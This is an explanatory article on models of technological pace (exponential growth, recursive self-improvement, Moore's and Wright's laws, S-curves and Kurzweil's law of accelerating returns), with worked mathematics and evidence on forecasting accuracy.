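# Exponential growth and recursive self-improvement as models of the pace of technological change

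## The basic ideas of growth curves and feedback loops

Exponential growth and recursive self-improvement are two models of how fast technology changes. In the first, some quantity, such as the number of transistors on a chip, grows by the same percentage in each equal period. In the second, a technology helps to produce its own next version. People now apply the second model mainly to artificial intelligence, where it means that AI systems contribute to the research that produces better AI systems. The term applies whether humans still do nearly all of that research or none of it. Economists, engineers and forecasters use both models to estimate how soon some capability will arrive, but they disagree about how far ahead either model is reliable. Much of the disagreement is about a small amount of mathematics and about what a given curve measures.

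### Growth rates, doubling times and logarithmic scales

The growth rate of a quantity is the percentage by which it increases in a given period. Growth is exponential when that percentage stays constant, so the amount added rises along with the quantity. A stock of 1,000 that grows by 10% a year gains 100 in the first year and 236 in the tenth. Under linear growth, it would gain 100 every year.

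Exponential growth also has a constant doubling time. For a growth rate g per period, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g) periods, which gives 35 years for growth of 2% a year and three years for growth of 26%. A quantity that doubles every D months multiplies by 2^(12/D) in a year. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, means growth of about 1.4-fold a year. A doubling time of seven months means 3.3-fold growth a year, and one of four months means 8-fold. Over five years, a quantity grows 380-fold if it doubles every seven months and 33,000-fold if it doubles every four, so a modest error in the doubling time can greatly change a forecast.

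On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the steps from 1 to 10, from 10 to 100 and from 100 to 1,000 are all the same height. Exponential growth is a straight line on this scale, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. If the line bends upward, the growth rate is rising, and the growth is super-exponential.

Some measures are already logarithms, which causes confusion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, gives the example of Elo ratings in chess. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's underlying strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. If a chess program gains 100 Elo points every year, its rating grows linearly, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, multiplying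 by about 1.8 each year. Both descriptions are correct, so saying that an ability "grows exponentially" means little unless the scale is known.

### One equation for three kinds of growth

Much of the literature on accelerating technology starts from a single equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the level of the technology, dA/dt is the speed at which that level rises, and k is a constant that scales the speed. The growth exponent p determines how strongly the level affects the speed, so doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^p. When p is 1, doubling the level doubles the speed, so the percentage growth rate stays constant and growth is exponential. As A rises, the percentage rate falls if p is below 1 and increases if p is above 1.

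The table shows four quantities that all start at 1 and at first grow by about 10% a year (k = 0.1). The last column adds a ceiling of 100 to the exponential case.

| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 1 with a ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 | 2.4 |
| 9.9 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 100 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | no value | 6.9 |
| 50 | 12 | 148 | no value | 60 |
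| 100 | 36 | 22,026 | no value | 99.6 |

The column for p = 2 stops because the quantity reaches infinity at year 10. The first doubling takes five years, the next two and a half, and the next one and a quarter, so infinitely many doublings take ten years in total. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. When p is above 1, this factor is less than one, so the doubling times have a finite sum. The date when the quantity reaches infinity is called a finite-time singularity. This date is very sensitive to p. Lowering p from 2 to 1.1 moves it from year 10 to year 100.

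People can use the equation without believing that a real quantity will become infinite. Forethought doubts that anyone in the field expects that. It treats the singularity as physicists often do, as a sign that some process missing from the model must take over before the predicted date. The equation may still fit well over a long stretch of growth before then.

Exponential growth also ends eventually, and the usual model of how it ends is the S-curve, or logistic curve. Its equation is dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where K is the ceiling. While A is small compared with K, the second term hardly matters and growth looks exponential. Growth is fastest at half the ceiling, then slows toward zero as A approaches K and the two terms cancel. In the table, the S-curve and the pure exponential differ by only 6% after twenty years, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide. By year 100 they differ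 by a factor of more than 200. Forecasters can therefore learn very little about the ceiling from early data and have to estimate it from something else.

### Feedback loops and what they can produce

A feedback loop is a process whose output becomes an input to its next round. A microphone near a loudspeaker, for example, picks up the amplified sound and sends it through the loudspeaker again, louder. Forethought points out that even this happens in steps, each taking about a tenth of a second if the two are 30 metres apart. The time each round takes is called the loop's generation time. In AI research it ranges from seconds, when a system rewrites the software tools around a model, to months for a new way of training models, to decades for a new chip manufacturing technology.

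A feedback loop does not guarantee acceleration. If the first round adds 1 to some capability and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds 2. When a loop does speed things up, writers tend to use the same words for three very different outcomes.

In a one-off speed-up, the feedback loop makes research faster by some multiple and then has no further effect. If the multiple is ten, a technology that had doubled every year doubles every 1.2 months from then on. Growth is still exponential, but ten times as fast.

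In self-sustaining acceleration, progress keeps speeding up because of its own feedback while outside inputs, such as people and computing hardware, stay fixed. For example, successive doublings might take 12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and 2.4. A laboratory that doubles its staff and computers every year may also speed up, but this acceleration is not self-sustaining because it would end when the staff and computers stopped growing.

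A finite-time singularity requires doubling times to shrink faster than in the previous example. If they halve each time, from 12 months to 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, they add up to 24 months, and the quantity grows without limit as the end of that period approaches. In the previous example, the sum of the doubling times has no limit, so the quantity keeps accelerating but remains finite on every date.

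The shape of a growth curve does not determine its speed. After two years, the one-off speed-up has produced twenty doublings, a millionfold gain, while the self-sustaining example has produced fewer than four and needs more than four years to overtake. This is why Forethought, which thinks singularities are harder to reach than many models imply, still considers a plain tenfold speed-up potentially dangerous. Such a speed-up would pack a decade of progress into each year.

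The case against singularities rests on generation time. If a round of the loop can never take less than some minimum, only a limited number of rounds fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite however large the gain per round. To reach infinity, the rounds would have to shrink towards zero length quickly enough, which Forethought considers highly unlikely for real research. So rising growth rates are weak evidence of a coming singularity. A quantity that grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on would be super-exponential but would never reach infinity. The simple equation with p above 1 leaves out this possibility, because all its super-exponential paths end in a singularity.

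### What "the pace of technology" refers to

A growth curve plots a quantity over time, and discussions of the pace of technology switch between at least four quantities. Inputs are the researchers, money and computing power that people put into a technology. Capability is what the technology can do. Adoption is how many people or firms use it. Effects on society are the changes in work, income, health or habits that result from its use.

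No fixed rule converts growth in computing power into growth in capability, capability into adoption, or adoption into effects. If some measure of capability doubles only when computing power quadruples, a fourfold yearly rise in computing power doubles capability each year. Adoption is limited by the size of the population. If 1% of a population uses a product and the number of users doubles every year, everyone will be using it in under seven years, even if its capability goes on doubling for decades. Effects can lag and then jump. A diagnostic program that halves its error rate every year may change nothing in hospitals until a regulator approves it, and then change a good deal in the following year.

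Arguments about AI often move from growth in capability to effects on society without acknowledging the step. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) extends a trend in which AI capabilities double every seven months, and projects that AI in 2030 would be roughly 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023. It also warns that society and policymakers may underestimate how rapid and disruptive the change will be. The warning may well be right, but the projection is weak support for it. A 5,000-fold gain is about twelve doublings, which would appear as twelve equal steps on a logarithmic measure of capability. Neither number measures how many firms will reorganise their work or how many people will lose or change jobs.

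### Experiments on how people misjudge exponential growth

People who forecast with exponential curves often do so on the grounds that intuition alone greatly underestimates exponential growth. PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data* describes a September 2025 essay by Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who compared talk of an AI bubble to the early misjudgment of Covid-19. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* also cites humanity's failure to understand the exponential function.

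The experimental evidence goes back to 1975, when the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to extend exponentially growing series by intuition. Two years later, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar restated the result as a formula: if a series grows as e^(bx), most people continue it as though b were about 0.20 of its true value when they see numbers, and 0.04 when they see a graph. In the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, for example, each term is about 2.7 times the last, and five steps later the series reaches 22,026. Someone who continued it with a fifth of the true exponent would expect about 400.

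Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) found in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* that additional data did not help people extend exponential series. Inverting the series so that it fell did help. When Timmers and Wagenaar gave Utrecht students falling series to extend, the typical student accounted for more than half of the exponent, and about a quarter answered correctly. The practical suggestion was to present growth as a decline, for instance by describing inflation in terms of how much petrol a dollar buys.

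These early experiments had a serious weakness, because five numbers do not determine a sixth. Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, objected that no continuation counts as correct unless the experimenter states the rule behind the series. Keren had done so in a 1983 experiment, telling Canadian subjects that an object had cost $0.61, $1.04, $1.76 and $3.00 in successive years, and that inflation was 70% a year and would stay at that rate. The price after 13 more years would be $2,971, but the median guess was $20.70. Jones accepted that people made this error but disputed the explanation. He argued that they fit a simpler curve, a quadratic, which gives $55 here, rather than applying the right formula with too small an exponent. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, called the much-cited 1975 study seriously flawed. The better evidence for the bias therefore comes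 from experiments that state the rule.

In the clearest of these, from March 2020, Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, asked 227 Swiss university students, none of them in science or engineering, about a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease. Half were told that cases grew by 26% a day, and the other half that they doubled every three days, which is the same rate. After 30 days there would be about a million cases. The median answer was 15,000 in the first group and 256,000 in the second, and 90% of the first group and 67% of the second guessed too low. When growth was slower, at 9% a day or a doubling every eight days, the true figure was about 13,000. The median guess was 5,000 from the growth rate and 15,000, slightly too high, from the doubling time. So the size of the error depends on how fast the growth is and how it is described. More than four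 in five students in each group believed that most of the others had guessed too low, so knowing about the bias did not eliminate it.

People also misremember past growth. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants in March 2020 estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their estimates rose almost in a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

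Logarithmic graphs make people less likely to underestimate exponential growth. Hutzler and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 people 20 epidemic graphs each; predictions fell far short on linear scales and came close to the target on logarithmic ones. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, found that people extend straight lines accurately and with little bias. But according to the editorial *Highlights in psychology*, Melnik-Leroy and colleagues found that people make more mistakes in describing a graph when its scale is logarithmic, though a short lesson reduced the difficulties with both kinds of scale. Calculators can fix arithmetic slips but not a mistaken idea of how exponential growth works,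 which Cordes, Foltice and Langer treat as a separate source of error in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*.

The bias is real, but it only partly supports exponential forecasts of technology. In the best experiments, the question specified the growth rate, so a low answer was wrong. Outside the laboratory, people usually disagree about whether the rate will hold, and someone who guesses low may have miscalculated or may expect the growth to slow. If the 26% daily growth in Schonger and Sele's imaginary month continued for ten more days, there would be about ten million cases, more than the population of Switzerland.

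## Extrapolating steady trends with Moore's law and Wright's law

Forecasters who extend a steady trend assume that its growth rate will hold. They mostly use two rules. Under Moore's law, progress depends on time, with another doubling every fixed number of years. Under Wright's law, it depends on production, and a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Moore's law began as an observation about computer chips in 1965, and Wright's law began as one about aeroplanes in 1936. Forecasters have since applied them to solar panels, plastics and beer.

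### Moore's forecast and its revision

Gordon Moore made his forecast while running research at Fairchild Semiconductor, before he co-founded the chip maker Intel. He argued that putting more components on a chip made each one cheaper, but also made the chip more likely to contain a flaw that ruined it. At any given time, therefore, some number of components gave the lowest cost per component. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put that number at 50 and observed that it had roughly doubled every year. He expected it to keep doubling for at least ten years and to reach 65,000 by 1975, sixteen doublings from the single transistor of 1959. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he had drawn his trend line through five data points.

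How well the forecast did depends on which chip one counts. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings in the decade instead of ten, so the result was about half of what Moore expected. Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, judges the forecast much less accurate. Moore later presented as confirmation a 16,384-bit memory chip that Intel soon withdrew, while Intel's general-purpose processor of 1975 had only 4,500 transistors.

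Ten years later, *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) attributed the growth since 1959 to three causes. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, which together made a 640-fold increase. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called circuit and device cleverness, meaning layouts that wasted less of the surface. Engineers had by then used up most of the wasted space, and he thought they could gain at most another factor of four. The 640-fold increase from larger chips and finer lines over 16 years amounts to one doubling every 1.7 years, and Moore suggested that the pace would slow to about one every two years by 1980.

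Moore correctly predicted the slower pace but expected it to start later than it did. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) explains that he was counting on a new kind of memory chip to keep the yearly doubling going for a few more years. The chip failed because natural background radiation disturbed it, and the slowdown came almost at once. Even so, by breaking the trend into its causes, Moore had foreseen a slowdown that he could not have predicted from the curve alone, which showed no sign of bending up to 1975.

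### Transistor counts, speed and cost after 1975

A two-year doubling has described transistor counts well over the long run. Doubling every two years from Intel's first microprocessor in 1971 gives 54 billion transistors for 2020, and TechInsights' *50 Billion Transistors in 50 Years* notes that Nvidia's A100 chip reached that number that year. The fit is poor over shorter periods. Tuomi found that counts on Intel's processors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the mid-1980s, and every 54 months across the early Pentium generations. The popular version of the law, a doubling every 18 months, is wrong for these chips. It gives about 1.4 billion transistors for 2000, when the Pentium 4 had 42 million.

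Other measures of progress stopped following the trend much earlier. For decades, smaller transistors had also switched faster. Flamm (2020), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, dates the end of this pattern to 2003 and 2004, when chips running at ever higher speeds began to produce more heat than manufacturers could cheaply remove. Manufacturers instead put several processors on each chip, which helps only with work that programmers can divide up. On standard tests of a single task using whole-number arithmetic, Intel's desktop processors improved by 58% a year in the late 1990s, but by 17% a year from 2005 to 2016.

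The cost of a transistor kept falling for longer. Each new generation of manufacturing technology made the smallest features about 30% narrower, which halved the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Processing a given area of silicon became only slightly more expensive, so the cost of a transistor roughly halved too. It fell 21% a year when generations came every three years, and almost 30% a year when they came every two.

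Around 2012 this became doubtful. Companies that design chips but pay others to make them complained that their cost per transistor had risen, although Flamm also reports Intel figures showing it still falling by 22% a year between 2012 and 2014. Prices suggest that the complaints were closer to the overall trend. South Korea's export price index for the main type of computer memory fell by 38% a year from 2005 to 2011, then rose slightly over the next five years. According to TechInsights' *History of the Microprocessor, Part 3*, the cost of a transistor has barely changed in more recent years. The consultancy Simon-Kucher projects a price of about $30,000 per silicon wafer for the newest generation, which the industry calls 2 nm, and says that smaller transistors are no longer cheaper.

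Whether Moore's law has survived depends on the version. The number of transistors on the largest chips followed the trend for half a century, but the original version, which was about the cheapest way to make a component, did not hold for that long.

### Whether the industry made Moore's law come true

Moore came to think that his law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress", as van Gerven quotes him in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*. The law could plausibly have done this by giving suppliers a shared completion date that they all believed in. A new generation of chips needs printing equipment, materials and design software from many companies, and none of these is much use until the others are ready.

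The best evidence for this comes from the 1990s. SEMATECH, a consortium of American chip makers, sponsored a shared roadmap with the stated aim of introducing new generations of chips sooner. According to Flamm, they began to arrive every two years instead of every three, and roughly kept that pace until 2014. The roadmap may not be the only cause, because Intel had fallen behind in manufacturing and had its own reasons to hurry. Tuomi rejects the idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy altogether. In his view, the industry grew quickly because of unusual economic conditions, above all demand for almost anything it could make.

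The roadmap probably affected the trend's pace more than its existence. Heat stalled clock speeds in 2004 while the roadmap was still in force, and many products without a roadmap have become cheaper at a fairly steady rate. But a planned trend lasts only while companies are willing to pay for it, and chip makers have needed ever more researchers to keep up. Simon-Kucher counts a dozen manufacturers at the leading edge in 2000, six in 2010 and three in 2026.

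### Wright's law and growing production

In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of an aeroplane falls as a power of the number already built. In symbols:

C = C₁x^(−w)

Here x is cumulative production, the number of units made so far, C₁ is the cost of the first unit, and w sets how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so if the cost falls by 20% per doubling, w is about 0.32. Engineers call the graph of cost against x an experience curve, and the usual explanation is that people get better at making something with practice. The cost of Ford's Model T followed the rule quite well, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010).

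To compare the two laws, researchers restate Moore's law in terms of cost, as C = C₀e^(−mt), where t is time and m is the rate of decline. If production grows exponentially, as e^(gt), cumulative production grows at the same rate g. Replacing t with the logarithm of cumulative production, divided by g, gives Wright's law with w = m/g, as the economist Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979.

If a product's output grows by 40% a year, its cumulative production doubles every 2.06 years. If its cost falls by 20% with each doubling, then each year the cost is multiplied by 0.8^(1/2.06), or about 0.90. Plotted against time, the cost would fall by a steady 10% or so a year, which fits Moore's law perfectly.

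Forecasts from the two laws differ only when production departs from its trend. If annual output in this example levelled off, cumulative production at that point would equal 3.5 years of output at that rate. It would then take 3.5 years to double, 7 years to double again and 14 years to double a third time. After those 24.5 years, the cost would have fallen by 49% under Wright's law and by 93% under Moore's.

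Governments that subsidise a young technology are in effect relying on Wright's law, since under Moore's law the extra production would not affect cost. They cannot easily test this assumption with past data. Low prices also attract buyers, so cost and production would move together even if nobody learned anything from making the product.

### Tests on past data

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six such formulas on 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, computer hardware and energy, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They used hindcasting, which meant choosing a past year, fitting each formula only to the data available by then, forecasting later costs and measuring the error.

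Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The gap was small because cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, so few cases could distinguish the two laws. A later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017), again found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws' forecasts usually erred in the same direction by a similar amount. In the data of Nagy and colleagues, errors differed between technologies by about ten times as much as they differed between laws. A formula that combined both laws fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it.

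They measured error on a logarithmic scale and found that its square root rose in a straight line, by about 2.5% for each year ahead. For example, using data up to 2009, they expected household solar electricity to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they expected 2 cents, with a wider range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress*, built a model that explains why errors grow. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

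y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

In the random walk model, the log cost y changes each year by a steady amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock n. Shocks are permanent, so if a shortage of materials pushes the cost up this year, next year's forecast starts from the higher cost. A forecast from a fitted trend line would instead return immediately to the line. The random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

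A forecaster can estimate the drift from m past yearly changes and extend it τ years from the latest cost. The expected squared error of this forecast is proportional to τ + τ²/m. The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate however good the drift estimate is. The second comes from the error in that estimate, which is added again each year. The table shows the square root of this expression, which is the typical forecast error as a multiple of a typical one-year shock.

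| Years ahead | 5 past changes | 33 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 5.7 |

Farmer and Lafond checked this against 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, each based on only five past changes and reaching up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Shocks tended to carry over from one year to the next, and once the model allowed for this, it matched the observed errors well. Over the longest forecast periods, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

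They could therefore give realistic odds for a forecast. The price of solar modules had been falling by about 10% a year, with yearly shocks of about 15%. Extending this trend from $0.82 per watt in 2013 gives about $0.15 by 2030, in 2013 dollars. They estimated about a 5% chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

### Solar power and the International Energy Agency

Solar power is the best-known case of experts forecasting less accurately than a simple trend. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 money. By 2013, the price had fallen by a factor of about 2,330, adjusted for inflation. Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated* compares the growth in installations with projections by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body whose annual *World Energy Outlook* guides many governments and companies. The IEA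 projected growth of 16% to 32% a year from 1998 to 2010, but the actual average was 38%. Over twelve years, the projected rates would multiply capacity by 6 to 28, and the actual rate by nearly 50.

The agency's projections were also oddly flat. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* discusses a well-known chart by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares successive editions with actual installations. Each year the agency raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then projected that they would stay about level. In the main scenario of the 2018 edition they even declined, to 90 gigawatts a year by 2035, as pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported. According to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*, the 2025 edition's scenarios have the world adding an average of 540 to 650 gigawatts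 a year until 2035, at least six times the 2018 edition's figure for 2035.

The IEA answers that these are scenarios, not forecasts, and its director, Fatih Birol, repeated the point in PV Tech's *Economic and demographic trends to create opportunities for solar*. The main scenarios show what would follow from a given set of government policies. If governments later adopt stronger ones, solar will outgrow the scenario even if the model is perfect. The agency also publishes forecasts for the next few years, and in *Global renewable capacity is set to grow strongly, driven by solar PV* it expects renewable capacity to more than double by 2030.

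This defence is fair for any one edition but less convincing for a series that missed in the same direction. pv magazine's *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) describes a study of every edition from 1993 to 2022, which found that even the most progressive scenarios had vastly underestimated renewables, especially solar. The same editions had been largely accurate about total energy demand. If policy surprises were the whole explanation, the agency could have learned to expect them. Yet in 2023 it still raised its estimate of renewable capacity growth to 2030 by 62% in a single year, according to a calculation reported by S&P Global (2023).

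*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a comparison of expert judgement with formulas based on Moore's and Wright's laws for predicting the costs of six energy technologies. The formulas did better, but all the methods tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall.

Extrapolation erred in the opposite direction on the amount of solar power. Farmer and Lafond calculated that if past growth continued, solar could provide 20% of the world's energy by 2027, and contrasted this with an IEA scenario in which it reached 16% of electricity in 2050. Solar will fall far short of the 2027 figure. It supplied about 7% of electricity in 2024, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production is more likely than cost to depart from an exponential path. Solar power cannot supply more energy than the world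 uses, while its price can keep halving indefinitely without reaching zero.

### How famous trends mislead

Successful extrapolations such as Moore's law are a biased sample, because a trend becomes famous by lasting. If 100 technologies all improve steadily and each has an even chance of stalling in any decade, about six will still be improving after 40 years. Their records will look like proof of some underlying law, yet each will still have an even chance of stalling in the next decade. Real trends presumably differ in how robust they are, so a long record is some evidence that a trend will continue, because fragile trends tend to stall sooner. But it is weaker evidence than it would be if someone had picked the technology at the start.

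The statistical tests reduce this problem but do not remove it. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and excluded 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, including crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity. They made that choice using the full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Both teams also used whatever data they could find, and people are more likely to keep long records of products that succeed.

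Famous trends are also unusually fast. Of the 66 technologies, only five became cheaper by 30% a year or more: transistors, computer memory, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. The rest became cheaper by at most 12% a year. Technologies that improved faster also tended to have larger yearly shocks, so the fastest trends were the hardest to forecast precisely.

It would have been difficult to choose between nuclear and solar power in advance. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells were first put to practical use two years later, on a satellite. Over the following decades, the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States roughly doubled or tripled, while experts kept forecasting costs about a third of the actual ones.

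## S-curves and whether new technologies keep a trend going

A trend that is about to stall usually looks the same as one that will last. Writing the S-curve's equation as a percentage growth rate makes the reason clear:

(dA/dt)/A = k(1 − A/K)

As before, A is the level of the technology and K is its ceiling, while k is the growth rate when the technology is new. The growth rate falls in a straight line as A rises. It is close to k at first, half of k when A reaches half the ceiling, and zero at the ceiling. Solving the equation gives the level at any time t:

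A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here t₀ is the midpoint, the date when A reaches half its ceiling.

### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

Suppose two technologies both start out growing at 10% a year, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other 1,000. At level 5, the first grows at 9.5% a year and the second at 9.95%, a difference of less than half a percentage point. If growth also varies by two percentage points from year to year for unrelated reasons, a forecaster would need about 80 yearly observations at that level to tell the rates apart.

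In practice the task is harder still, because nobody knows the initial rate exactly. Growth of 9.5% at level 5 fits an initial rate of 10% and a ceiling of 100 as well as it fits an initial rate of 9.55% and a ceiling of 1,000. Only a clear fall in the growth rate can distinguish the two cases. At level 50, the first technology grows at 5% a year and the second at about 9.1%.

For some S-curves, even perfect early data would not reveal the ceiling. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a quantity that grows exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling and only then starts to slow. Up to that point, curves with different ceilings are identical. New products may spread this way if the enthusiasts who buy first behave differently from everyone else.

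Fitting an S-curve to early data usually gives a ceiling that is too low. When Sandberg and colleagues refitted a curve to a simulated epidemic as cases accumulated, the estimated midpoint stayed close to the present until the real midpoint arrived, so the estimated ceiling was only about twice the current level. They suggest treating such an estimate as a lower bound, unless there is reason to expect an abrupt stop. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, warns that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as possible, and recommends choosing the fit with the highest ceiling.

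The choice of data can matter even more. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the physicist Modis (2012) fitted S-curves to world population over two periods. Data from 1900 to 2009 gave a ceiling below 10 billion people, while data from the past 2,000 years gave 1.75 trillion. He put the error in the larger figure at up to 75%, which would still leave it more than forty times the smaller.

### Trends that stopped and trends that only seemed to

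Airliner speed is one trend that leveled off. The DC-3, which entered service in 1936, cruised at about 200 miles an hour, and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at nearly 600. If speeds had kept tripling every 22 years, airliners would have reached about 16,000 miles an hour by 2024, close to the speed of a satellite. They now fly no faster than the 707 did. Air resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound, which is about 660 miles an hour at cruising altitude. An engineer in 1958 could have predicted the limit from this fact, but not from the past speeds of airliners.

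Sandberg and colleagues describe a steady stream of predictions that world oil production would soon peak. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. American production did peak in 1970, but it passed that level in 2018 after companies learned to extract oil from shale. World production, however, has kept rising. The forecasters had plenty of data and a sensible reason to expect a limit, since the amount of oil in the ground is finite. But the amount worth extracting depends on prices and methods, and it grew as those changed.

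S-curves sometimes forecast well. Modis fitted one to AIDS deaths in the United States up to 1988, which gave a ceiling of 2.3% of all deaths, and the figures for the next ten years followed the curve closely. But the same method led him to conclude that the boom in internet use was over. He expected the share of people online outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18% to 33% in ten years, with a lull of about a decade before the next wave of growth. The lull never came, and by 2024 about two-thirds of the world's population was online.

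### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that individual methods follow S-curves but denies that this stops the overall trend. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) starts from the premise that each stage of technology supplies the tools for the next. Engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's chips, for example, so progress speeds up. People also invest more in improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. Any one method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually exhausts its potential, but he argues that engineers then turn to a new method and growth continues. Kurzweil concludes that progress as a whole is at least exponential, and that its growth rate is also rising exponentially.

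Ray Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the 21st century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He calls the steepest part of this curve the Singularity, meaning change so fast and profound that it breaks with all previous history. He says that growth rates would remain finite, so this is not a finite-time singularity.

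Kurzweil's main example was the cost of computing, which can be measured, unlike a "year of progress". He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the 20th century. The machines used five successive technologies: mechanical parts, electrical relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. By his account, speed for a given cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

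### An independent test on the cost of computing

The economist Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, assembled a larger series that can be used to check Kurzweil's. It covers 253 devices and uses calculation by hand as its baseline. One unit of computing power is roughly the ability to add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds. Nordhaus measured early machines mainly by how long they took to add, and later ones mainly by standard tests of more complex tasks. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, took a similar approach to chips sold up to 2022.

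The table converts the logarithmic rates in both papers into ordinary percentages.

| Series | Period | Yearly fall in the cost of computing | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, all machines | Before 1945 | 0.6% | over a century |
| | 1945–1955 | 36% | 1.5 years |
| | 1955–1965 | 35% | 1.6 years |
| | 1965–1975 | 30% | 1.9 years |
| | 1975–1985 | 19% | 3.2 years |
| | 1985–1995 | 52% | 0.9 years |
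| | 1995–2006 | 46% | 1.1 years |
| Coyle and Hampton, general-purpose processors | 2000–2005 | 36% | 1.5 years |
| | 2005–2015 | 19% | 3.4 years |
| | 2015–2022 | 3% | 21 years |
| Coyle and Hampton, graphics processors | 2006–2015 | 28% | 2.1 years |
| | 2015–2022 | 17% | 3.7 years |

Nordhaus's figures support Kurzweil's view that costs kept falling as vacuum tubes gave way to transistors and then to microprocessors. Costs were already falling fast well before the integrated circuit, so Moore's law continued a decline that other methods had started.

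Before 1945, the cost of computing fell too little to distinguish statistically from no change, even though inventors had moved from hand calculation to mechanical and then electromechanical machines. Kurzweil's doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950 implies a 10,000-fold improvement, whereas Nordhaus's fitted rates imply about a 12-fold one over the same period, nearly all of it after 1945. Nordhaus's figures for early machines are rough, and some estimates differ by a factor of three, but that is far too little to explain the difference.

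The growth rate did not rise steadily after 1945 either. Progress slowed until the mid-1980s, then became faster than ever, and has slowed again since about 2005. As general-purpose processors stalled, a new kind of chip, the graphics processor, took over. Companies had designed these chips for video and games, but from about 2010 researchers increasingly used them for machine learning, which needs many calculations at once. Graphics processors kept the cost of computing falling, but from 2015 to 2022 it fell only about half as fast each year as it had on general-purpose processors before 2005.

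### Objections to the law and Kurzweil's replies

Kurzweil argues that each stage speeds up the next, and he draws on evidence from far beyond computing. He points to the shrinking intervals between major events, from billions of years for the first cells to a few years for the World Wide Web. Critics object that people know more about recent events and so list more of them. A scholar in 1700 might also have found that milestones became more frequent towards their own time.

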